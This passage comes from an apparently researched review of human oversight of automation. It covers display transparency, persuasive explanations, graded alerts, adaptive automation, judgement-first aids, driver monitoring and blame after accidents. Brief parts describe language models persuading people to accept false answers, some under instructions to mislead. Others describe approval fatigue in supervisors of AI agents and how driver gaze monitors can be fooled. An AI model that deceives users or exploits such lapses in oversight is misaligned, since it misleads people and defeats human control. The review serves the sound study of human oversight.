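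The effects on awareness and workload are less consistent. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, tested 34 ship navigators as they interpreted information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved their awareness without adding to their workload, with some qualification about how long they took to understand the display.

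Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons had the opposite effect on 24 US Army aviators, raising their workload and making them worse at understanding the situation and anticipating what came next. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), the aviators did four tasks at once in a simple simulator: tracking a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and watching for lights. Automation could take over a task when a computer model estimated that the aviator had too much to do, and hand one back when the aviator had too little.

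These two results are compatible because the navigators' task was to interpret the display, while for the aviators it was an extra thing to read when they were already busy. The army simulator was also much simpler than a cockpit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real flying.

Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Skraaning and colleagues examined tests of the best-known model of transparency, which has three levels: the automation's aims, reasoning and predictions. They found little or no effect on awareness and mostly weak effects on workload. They also found that researchers had built quite different displays from the same model, so a poor result may reflect a poor display rather than a flaw in the principle.

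### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

An explanation can help a person find the error in wrong advice or make the wrong advice more convincing. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system gave them advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw a separate assessment based on each source, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The advice was right 75% of the time.

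| Display | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The richer displays led to more correct decisions, but mainly because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was right 75% of the time. All four groups did worse than the AI alone, so they would have made more correct decisions by following it every time.

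Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with advice alone, the display with both additions led people to follow correct advice in 7.2 more of every 100 decisions and wrong advice in 2.0 more. If following wrong advice does more than 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the additions make the display worse overall. That could easily be true in a cockpit, where rejecting correct advice may waste a few minutes and following wrong advice may destroy the aircraft. But a cockpit aid should be right far more than 75% of the time, which would raise the threshold above 3.6.

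Showing the separate assessments significantly reduced how often people rejected wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations produced a smaller drop that could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that they made errors either harder or easier to catch.

People followed the advice more when they saw that the two assessments agreed, but hardly changed their behaviour when they saw a conflict. The researchers chose the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. This makes the result easy to interpret, but it is a little unfair to the participants, since two sources that agree are usually better evidence than one.

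Other recent studies also found that AI aids persuaded people who weren't good at telling right advice from wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models could persuade people to accept false answers to scientific reasoning questions. When people received outside feedback, they relied less on a model that had misled them than on one that had been helpful, but still too much. Those who recognised that a model was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead.

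*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether language models' justifications help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and found that they do this poorly. Both remedies it proposes add information that was not in the original justification. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made mistakes more often than people who saw none.

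Professional pilots can have this problem too. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 32 airline pilots a tablet aid for choosing where to land when they could not continue to their destination. In one scenario, Hamburg had closed and the aid favoured Hanover. This was a sensible choice except that many other flights would also divert there, and the aid did not consider traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only the information in its table of airports.

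| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of information only | 1 of 8 |
| Table with recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Table with highlighted concerns, available throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group that saw recommendations alone differed significantly from the group that saw the plain table. Each group had eight pilots, so the other differences are uncertain. Two pilots in the recommendation group did think of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to work out their own options.

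The highlights were meant to explain what might be wrong with each airport, but they also influenced decisions. The aid marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways acceptable. But the aid did help pilots decide faster after an engine failure in another scenario, where those with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table.

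Most of the evidence that transparency helps people check advice comes from a different kind of task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. If the aid had overlooked rain on the route, for example, the symbol for rain was missing from its graph.

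With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice but rejected wrong advice only about as often as before, even though the display exposed the aid's errors. They also decided faster and reported less workload. The display did help them tell good advice from bad. If it had only made the aid more persuasive, they would have accepted more wrong advice too.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also found that transparency improved accuracy, while feedback meant to correct people's trust did not. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people examined extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it. Removing the recommendation may therefore make people think more without improving their decisions.

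The explanations in the two groups of studies differed in how easily people could check them. The vehicle display showed individual steps that a student could compare with the map, whereas a written case for a car's price gave the buyer little to compare it with. The students also found out the right answer after each of 200 missions, so they had many chances to learn how the aid went wrong. Explanations therefore seem most useful when they point to something the operator can check independently and has practised checking, although an operator in a hurry may not check it.

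### Alerts that show how likely they are to be right

An alert also gives advice, and crews need to know how far to believe it, since even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose a fault is present in 1% of checks, and a monitor sounds in 95% of the checks with a fault and 5% of those without. In 10,000 checks, it will sound for 95 real faults and 495 times when nothing is wrong, so the chance that an alert is right is:

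95 / (95 + 495) = 16.1%

This chance depends on the conditions as well as the monitor. If the fault were present in 10% of checks, as might happen with icing on a flight through freezing cloud, the same alert would be right 68% of the time. A computer with a reasonable estimate of how common the fault is could do this calculation for the crew, who can't be expected to do it in flight.

A graded alert has more than one level, so it can separate strong evidence from weak. Most monitors measure some quantity, such as vibration, and sound when it passes a threshold. Assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not there is a fault. The figures above then imply that the two averages are 3.29 standard deviations apart (1.645 + 1.645). Suppose the designer adds a higher threshold that only 0.1% of fault-free checks exceed. About 58% of faults will still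 exceed it, and the alerts divide as follows:

| Alert in 10,000 checks | Real faults | False alarms | Chance that the alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alert | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Graded: warning | 58 | 10 | 85% |
| Graded: caution | 37 | 485 | 7% |

The sensor is no more accurate and still misses five faults, but the crew now knows which 68 of the 590 alerts most deserve an immediate response. However, if the crew learns to ignore the cautions because 93% of them are false, it will miss another 37 faults, and the share of faults it responds to will fall from 95% to 58%.

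Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. According to the review in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Wiczorek and Manzey found in 2014 that people did better with graded alarms than with two-state alarms. Bartlett and McCarley, in 2017 and 2019, found no benefit when an aid showed its certainty about whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. People in the experiments that found a benefit also had another task to do. They may have needed the grades to decide which alerts to check, whereas people with a single task could examine every case.

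The vehicle experiment also tested confidence labels. About half of the students saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers told them these meant 90% and 60%. The labels did not improve accuracy overall. When the aid was less confident, students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice and took longer to decide.

McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that displaying the aid's confidence made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about icing. Some of those pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked because that advice was right only 25% of the time, while high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time. If there were two possible diagnoses and equal amounts of low- and high-confidence advice, accepting all of it would give 57% correct decisions, and rejecting the low-confidence advice would give 82%. With the students'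 aid, the same strategy would have reduced accuracy from 75% to 65%, because even its less confident advice was usually right. Operators therefore need to know whether "low confidence" means that the advice is probably wrong or only that it needs a check.

### Design rules and their costs

**Displays should show changes and the next action as well as the current mode.** Woods and Sarter want displays that mark each transition, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. The moving map already does this for the route, and they suggest a similar picture of the vertical path. The evidence for this rule is that crews miss changes in mode labels. This shows that the old displays are weak, but not that a particular new one will work. Following the rule would require redesigning the whole set of displays. If designers instead add one more indicator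 after each incident, the crew has more to search through and may notice less.

**Displays should show how much the automation is compensating before it reaches its limit.** This recommendation is based on incidents in which automation masked ice or engine trouble until it could no longer compensate. A single alarm at a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late, so Woods and Sarter recommend a signal that becomes more prominent in stages. The signal could also show when the pilot and the automation are moving the same control surface in opposite directions, as happened on the 737 MAX. It could distract crews unnecessarily, for instance if it keeps appearing in turbulence, so designers have to test it on crews who are busy with something else.

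**Displays should show what the aid has left out of the current decision.** In *Beyond Recommendations*, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the aid had taken into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. Six pilots overlooked the traffic at Hanover despite a general statement that the aid had limits, so a reminder probably has to appear with the recommendation. This gives pilots more text to read, and designers can list only the omissions they know about. Displays should also show what will remain after a failure. A list of lost functions is useful, but the crew of Air France 447 also needed a message that identified the airspeed problem.

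**Displays should give operators evidence they can check, especially when sources conflict.** Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they disagree, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability. They suggest this because they found that visible agreement made people more compliant, but they have not tested the new design. People might still learn to treat the absence of a conflict message as a sign that the advice is right. Checking also takes time, so giving operators evidence to check suits a diversion decision better than a collision warning.

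Vogl and colleagues recommend showing detailed reasoning only on request during busy periods, because constant explanations raised the aviators' workload. But a pilot who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask for the explanation. The mode, the next action and the distance to a limit should therefore stay visible, even when the reasons for them are hidden.

**Designers should grade alerts when the crew is too busy to check them all, and training should cover what each grade means.** The evidence comes from experiments in which people had a second task. The response to the lower grade should be quick enough that crews keep making it, such as a glance at one other instrument. If the only possible response to a caution is a long checklist, crews will probably start to ignore the caution, and the designer would do better to improve the sensor.

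## Keeping the crew active and ready to take over

A display can show a pilot that the autopilot will reach its limit in three minutes, but the pilot still has to notice this and fly the aircraft. After hours of only watching, a crew may do both poorly, even with a good display.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make this argument about people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves. Supervisors can read an agent's plans and actions, but these arrive faster than anyone can review them. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make supervisors think, and employers to rotate supervisors and maintain their skills. They did not test these remedies, but researchers have tested similar ones in simulated aircraft,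 cars and industrial plants.

Having less to do doesn't always leave a person with more attention to spare. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had 12 pilots steer along a path, watch a panel of lights and gauges, and deal with targets on the ground. In one version, the computer found, identified and fired at each target, and in another it left the firing to the pilot. Hancock expected full automation to help the pilots most with their other tasks, but they responded to the lights and gauges faster when they did the firing themselves. With full automation, they still had to watch the computer so they could report how many targets it had destroyed correctly. That duty may explain much of the difference, but real crews also have to watch their automation.

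### Automation that shifts tasks during operation

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine while they work. For example, a computer might tune the radios when a pilot is busy and return the task when the flight is quiet. Each system needs a trigger for these transfers, which can be a command from the operator, a drop in the operator's performance, a sign of high workload such as a change in brain activity, or an event such as a reactor shutdown.

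A 2003 NASA review concluded that adaptive automation could solve some problems but would create new ones. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that adaptive automation generally improved performance, although most of the evidence came from students using simple simulations.

Testing whether the timing of help matters requires comparing it with similar help given at other times. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2003 experiment by Sebok and colleagues in which one group of students received help with a tracking task when their brain activity indicated rising workload. A second group received help on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two.

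Many studies have no such comparison. Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation had average benefits of about 0.35 standard deviations for task performance, 0.30 for safety measures such as responding to failures, and 0.50 for workload. An effect of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of the comparison group. But some of the comparison groups worked entirely by hand, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. O'Hara and Higgins think adaptive automation is likely to raise workload compared with automation that stays on.

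None of the 35 studies measured whether people keep their skills over the long term, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

### Who should start the shift

When only the operator can start a shift in control, researchers often call the automation adaptable. *Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Design* (Prinzel and Kaber, 2006) reviewed both approaches for NASA. The operator knows when an adaptable system has shifted, but has to notice the need, decide, and give the command, probably while already busy. O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes skip such actions to save effort.

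In a 2012 experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, students supervised several uncrewed vehicles. They performed better and felt more confident, but had a higher workload, when they chose the level of automation themselves than when their performance determined it. Johnson's meta-analysis also found that triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. One reason may be that people resent losing a task when they are already correcting a small error. Help also arrives only after performance has fallen.

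*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes two experiments for NASA meant to combine the advantages of both approaches. In the first, 17 students kept the water in two reservoirs between set limits, reset any gauge that rose too high, and clicked on a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over the gauges. The students did best when the computer switched this automation on and they decided when to switch it off, but they relied on it heavily. They also made more mode errors, here meaning attempts to reset a gauge the computer was already handling, when the computer started the shifts in control.

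In the second experiment, one version of the computer signalled that it was time for a shift and left the student to make it. Students made proportionally fewer mode errors this way than when the computer switched the automation on by itself. Because they made the shift themselves, the new division of work was hard to miss. This seems best when the operator has a few seconds to respond. An incapacitated pilot can't respond, so a system for that emergency has to act alone.

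### Handing work back to someone who is overloaded

A system that gives tasks back to the operator can do so at a bad time. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found in 2011 that switching between levels of automation harmed students' performance when the students were already busy. The switch is itself an interruption, because the operator has to work out what has changed and who is now doing what.

Event triggers carry this risk too. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a computer can carry out normal operations such as a startup. O'Hara and Higgins report that the computer switches to manual control when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change such as an emergency shutdown. This stops a program for normal operations from continuing in a situation it may not suit, but it also returns work to the operators just when they have to find out what went wrong.

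NuScale, a company designing small reactors, planned a different response. When O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016, the unfinished design called for automation to silence a reactor's alarms after a shutdown and rearrange the main display to show relevant information. The operators would still make the decisions, but they would have fewer alarms to silence and fewer displays to find. The same idea could help a crew after a failure. A workload monitor cannot keep a broken autopilot running, but other automation could take over the radios or hold back minor messages while the pilots fly.

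A badly chosen threshold can also make tasks move back and forth between the pilot and the computer. Suppose the computer takes over a task when the pilot's workload score reaches 70 and returns it when the score falls below 70. If the score moves between 69 and 71 every few seconds, the task will keep changing hands. The designer could prevent this by having the computer take the task at 70 but return it only after the score has stayed below 50 for a minute. However, if the computer also waits for a lasting change before taking a task, help may come late when the change is real. In Montgomery's second experiment, a rule that required performance to keep changing beyond the threshold improved performance without heavy reliance on automation, although students did slightly worse on the secondary tasks.

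### Scheduled manual periods

A simpler method is to have people do the automated task by hand for a short time during operation. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. As in the 1993 experiment on complacency, participants had to do two other tasks and catch any engine problem the automation missed.

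In one group, everyone monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. The remaining participants had the automation on throughout. All the groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups with a manual period caught significantly more after it, even though the automation was monitoring the engines again.

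O'Hara and Higgins put the improvement at about 66%. If this is a relative gain, someone who previously caught 30 failures in 100 would now catch about 50. The improvement required little manual monitoring, since automation monitored the engines for at least 80 of the 90 minutes. The experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a ten-hour flight, because only 40 minutes remained after the manual period. It was also the only study O'Hara and Higgins found that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures, and its participants were not professionals.

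Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a faded skill, so the improvement probably came from better understanding or attention. Doing the task may have reminded participants what a real malfunction looked like, or restored their habit of checking the gauges. A 2003 study by Ryser offers some support for the role of understanding. Trainee operators who had practised running a simulated chemical plant at several levels of automation understood the automation's role better than those who had practised mainly by hand or mainly with high automation.

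A fixed schedule for manual control does not adjust to how busy the person is. In a 2007 experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues, people played Tetris with or without a projection of where the falling block would land. Switching in either direction disrupted their thinking. In the hardest games, they did better when the projection came on, while in the easiest they did better when it went off. Manual periods therefore belong in quiet stretches, and the crew should be able to postpone them.

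Another danger of returning a task to people who monitor it poorly is that they may be doing badly because they already have too much to do, and the task would add to the problem. Doing the task can help if they have instead stopped paying attention. In other experiments, such as a 2011 study of drone operators by Calhoun and colleagues, the computer gave people *more* help when their performance fell. The computer can't choose the right response from a performance score alone, so it also needs a measure of the person's workload.

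### Asking for a judgement before giving advice

Designers can ask the operator to decide before a decision aid gives its advice. For example, a pilot choosing a diversion airport might have to enter a choice before the aid's recommendation appears. This gives the pilot a reason to look at the weather and runways, and prevents the recommendation from influencing that first choice.

In an early test in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues analysed the choices of 199 people who picked healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestions and explanations at once. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI had misidentified the ingredient to replace, people with one of these obstacles chose the right one 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion at once. People without AI managed 49%, so the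 obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Across all the meals, the obstacles didn't significantly change accuracy. Answering first also had no clear advantage over clicking or waiting.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the method on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment at once. The other eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing it, and could then revise their answer.

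| Measure | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

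Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the clearest findings, deciding first lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If these figures were exact, deciding first would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. At the AI's actual error rate of 6% across all findings, an error made when the AI is wrong would have to do about eight times as much harm as one made when it is right for deciding first to reduce overall harm. With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain, but the calculation shows why deciding first suits decisions in which following wrong advice could be disastrous.

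The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's. They may have been confident, but people also become attached to decisions they have made. They rated the AI much lower than the other group did for speeding up their work, even though they took no longer on average. Operators who find a procedure slow may look for ways around it, such as entering any answer just to see the advice.

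The explanation an aid gives after a person's first decision also matters. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the person's own. People who decided first and then saw one of these explanations relied on wrong advice about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive. But as the title indicates, these explanations can also improve people's own skill, which would help if the aid later stopped.

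Another option is to give only part of the explanation, so that the person has to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), this reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and the other on correcting text. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that people who already tended to reason things through gained most from Buçinca's obstacles. The operators most likely to accept advice without thinking may therefore gain least from such methods.

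Designers also need to check whether an aid biases people's judgments, as well as how accurate those judgments are. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an aid that made recommendations with one that helped people examine their own hypotheses. People performed about equally well with both, but recommendations made them readier to say that something was present. Experts were better than novices at telling whether it was, but their threshold for saying yes shifted just as much.

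### Monitoring the driver's attention

A driver supervising automated steering has no regular decisions to make, so the car has to check the driver's attention in some other way. A sensor in the steering column can measure the small forces from the driver's hands, and another in the rim can detect touch. A camera can estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. If the driver seems inattentive for too long, the car shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and may then slow to a stop. Some cars then lock the driver out of the automation for a time or for the rest of the trip.

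Drivers can easily fool sensors in the steering wheel by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or by hanging a weight on the wheel. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are harder to fool, but their effectiveness depends heavily on the rule for interpreting the gaze. Under BlueCruise's rule, a driver who glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds after every 5 seconds away could avoid every alert while watching the road only about 4% of the time.

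A better rule would add up the time spent looking away. A limit of 10 seconds in any 30 would have triggered another alert for the driver in the San Antonio crash, because he looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Such a rule would have to allow for glances at the mirrors, which are part of driving.

No gaze rule can detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Similarly, some students in the space-capsule experiment opened the right readings without taking them in. Measuring brain or heart activity might reveal more, but O'Hara and Higgins warn that these measures can change rapidly and that movement, speech and emotion can also affect them.

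Alerts can correct a lapse when it happens. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, a system alerted drivers when they drifted from their lane and then warned them if they didn't respond. Drivers stayed closer to the centre with this system than with a constant display of their position. O'Hara and Higgins point out that this may reflect the advantage of an alert over a display. The drivers were also doing the steering, whereas someone who only supervises may look up at each alert and then return to their phone.

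A lockout is meant to change this habit by giving the driver a reason to pay attention before the alert comes. Researchers could test whether it works by measuring how quickly drivers notice an unexpected hazard when no alert has sounded. This would be a stronger test than the number of alerts, which would also fall if drivers learned to satisfy the sensor. A lockout that takes effect at once gives the steering back to someone who has just been inattentive, so the car should first confirm that the driver has taken over or bring itself to a stop.

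### The person works and the machine watches

Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the operator does the task and the machine monitors for errors. People are poor at monitoring, and doing the task keeps the operator in practice and aware of what is happening. If the machine stops working, the operator loses a safeguard but doesn't have to take over an unfamiliar task.

*Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype system in which the pilot flies the aircraft while a computer compares the flight with five sets of limits, including aerodynamic and structural ones. In its passive mode, the computer shows the pilot how close the aircraft is to these limits. In its active mode, it also corrects control inputs that would cause a loss of control. The researchers were still planning simulator tests with pilots, so the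 prototype shows that the design is possible but not that it makes flying safer.

In a 2014 driving-simulator experiment, Itoh and Inagaki compared ways to respond when a driver began to steer into another vehicle's path. Overriding the driver worked better than a warning or a stiffer steering wheel, which had similar results to each other. As in Inagaki's earlier experiments, drivers found the override less acceptable, so some might switch it off in their own cars.

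This arrangement loses much of the benefit of automation. Flying by hand for ten hours would exhaust a crew, and a computer makes constant small corrections more precisely than a pilot does. The operator may also rely on the safeguard and take less care. A monitor that can intervene can also cause an accident if its sensors give false readings, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Choosing methods for a cockpit, a car and a control room

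In a cockpit, periods of manual flying suit the quiet parts of a flight, when one pilot can fly and the other can monitor. The computer can suggest a change in the division of work and leave the change to the pilots. Asking the crew for their own judgement first suits the choice of a diversion airport, where they have minutes to think, but not a stall warning or a resolution advisory, which need an immediate response. For errors that develop within seconds, a machine that monitors the pilot is more useful, provided the crew knows what it can do and how to override it.

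A car usually has one driver, who has little training and may have only seconds to respond. If that driver supervises the automation, the car needs to monitor the driver's gaze and be able to stop safely. Having the driver steer while the car watches for hazards and brakes in an emergency avoids much of the problem, and seems the better choice where the automation can't warn the driver early enough that it is reaching its limits. A car shouldn't return the steering to test or restore a driver's attention, because the least attentive drivers are the least ready to steer.

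Control room operators usually have the most time to respond, so they can use methods that slow them down. NuScale planned to divide reactor startup into sequences and have operators check the result of each before starting the next. It also planned to have them periodically do automated tasks by hand. Operators could also record their own diagnosis of a slowly developing fault before seeing the computer's. During an emergency, the automation should take over routine work and return it only when operators are ready to take it back.

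## Who is held responsible afterwards

Some takeovers fail even with a trained and attentive crew, and then courts, employers and newspapers look for someone to hold responsible. They can mean several things by "responsible". Suppose a technician leaves tape over an aircraft's airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnects in cruise, the pilot pulls the nose up too sharply, and a standing passenger breaks an arm.

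The technician and the pilot both caused the injury, because it would not have happened if either had acted differently. Both also had duties beforehand, the technician to remove the tape and the pilot to control the aircraft. Whether they are to blame depends on what they could reasonably have done. If most trained pilots would have pulled up just as sharply with the same false readings, this pilot hardly deserves blame. Legal liability can fall on someone who made no mistake. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention requires the airline to compensate an injured passenger up to a fixed limit even if nobody was at fault.

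Accident investigators usually deal only with causes. The NTSB determines a probable cause, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A newspaper that reports "the pilot's inputs caused the stall" as "investigators blame the pilot" adds its own judgement.

Blame for a failed takeover depends largely on whether the person had the time, information and means to act. People should not be held responsible for more than they were able to do. But sometimes they lack the time, information or means because of their own earlier choice. A driver who is searching the floor for a phone doesn't know what is ahead, but could have kept looking at the road. Any judgment of blame therefore has to consider the minutes before the emergency as well.

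### The operator as a crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The public blames the nearest person, who had only limited control over what the system did, and pays less attention to the designers, managers and regulators who shaped it.

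Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened and stuck, so cooling water drained away. The backup supply couldn't get through because workers had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

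This case supports Elish's argument well. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. A presidential commission described these wider problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. The operators had working pumps and hours to act, but the control room gave them misleading information.

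Air France 447 supports the claim less clearly. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, so if it disconnects as specified and gives the required warning, it has worked correctly, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. This is a good criticism of certification. But BEA's report also covered training, displays and the misleading stall warning, and it was mainly American news coverage that reduced all this to pilots who had lost control. The pilot flying did cause the stall with his inputs, so reporting that fact doesn't misplace the cause.

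In the third case, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Prosecutors were still considering charges against the driver when Elish wrote. By March 2019 they had decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had been looking at a phone, according to the NTSB, and could have braked in time by watching the road, so some blame seems fair. But Uber had given one person a monitoring job that people do badly, with no automatic braking as a backup.

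Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to software. Elish infers that operators are most likely to take the blame just after a sudden, highly publicised accident.

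Researchers could test that prediction by comparing early and late news coverage of many accidents, but Elish did not do this. Three chosen cases and one exception can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. Elish also says the argument concerns public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, not legal liability.

A 2020 paper argues that airline pilots can no longer act well enough in an unexpected emergency to fulfil their legal responsibility. The law still gives them final authority and ultimate responsibility, but according to the paper, automation has taken over many of their decisions and narrowed what they perceive of the situation. The paper rejects sharing responsibility with the technology itself, partly because pilots would then have less reason to keep up their skills. It recommends designing cockpits so that pilots regain real control.

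The claim that pilots have lost practical authority is too general, because how much they have lost varies with the function. The claim fits the first 737 MAX accident well, because the crew did not know that MCAS existed, but it fits an ordinary autopilot badly, since the pilot can disconnect it with a thumb switch.

### Why one person should have the final duty

People who know they will have to account for their decisions may pay more attention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who flew a simulated mission with an imperfect aid. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed wrong advice less often. This is better evidence than the earlier finding that airline pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, because the researchers decided which students were accountable.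 But explaining oneself to an experimenter after an hour is a milder form of accountability than facing a criminal trial.

The other argument for a clear duty is that if several parties share it, nobody may have to answer for the result. A pilot can blame the autopilot, the airline can blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can blame the supplier of a sensor. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. There is also no time in an emergency to negotiate over who decides.

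These are good arguments for telling one person in advance that the final decision is theirs, but they don't show that this person should bear all the blame or cost afterwards. In November 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the people killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, although the captain had been in command of the aircraft. Fear of punishment also can't help a pilot notice a false sensor reading that no display reveals, and it may discourage the pilot from reporting a mistake that other crews could learn from. US aviation partly allows for this, because a pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, even though the pilot had a duty to comply.

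### What the law changes when automation stops

Under US regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. That legal responsibility is the same whether the autopilot is on, off or failing. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the flight rules as far as necessary. But the regulation does not guarantee the pilot a minimum time to take over. The information and means the pilot has for doing so depend on other rules, such as those that require a warning when the autopilot disengages.

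The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, similarly requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. It allows driver assistance that meets UN technical regulations or that the driver can override or switch off. If the assistance stops, the driver already has the duty to steer and brake. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States has joined, also requires a driver who can control the vehicle.

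Since July 2022, an amendment to the Vienna Convention has treated the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The amendment lets countries relieve the person of the driving task but leaves them to decide what happens when the system returns control to the person.

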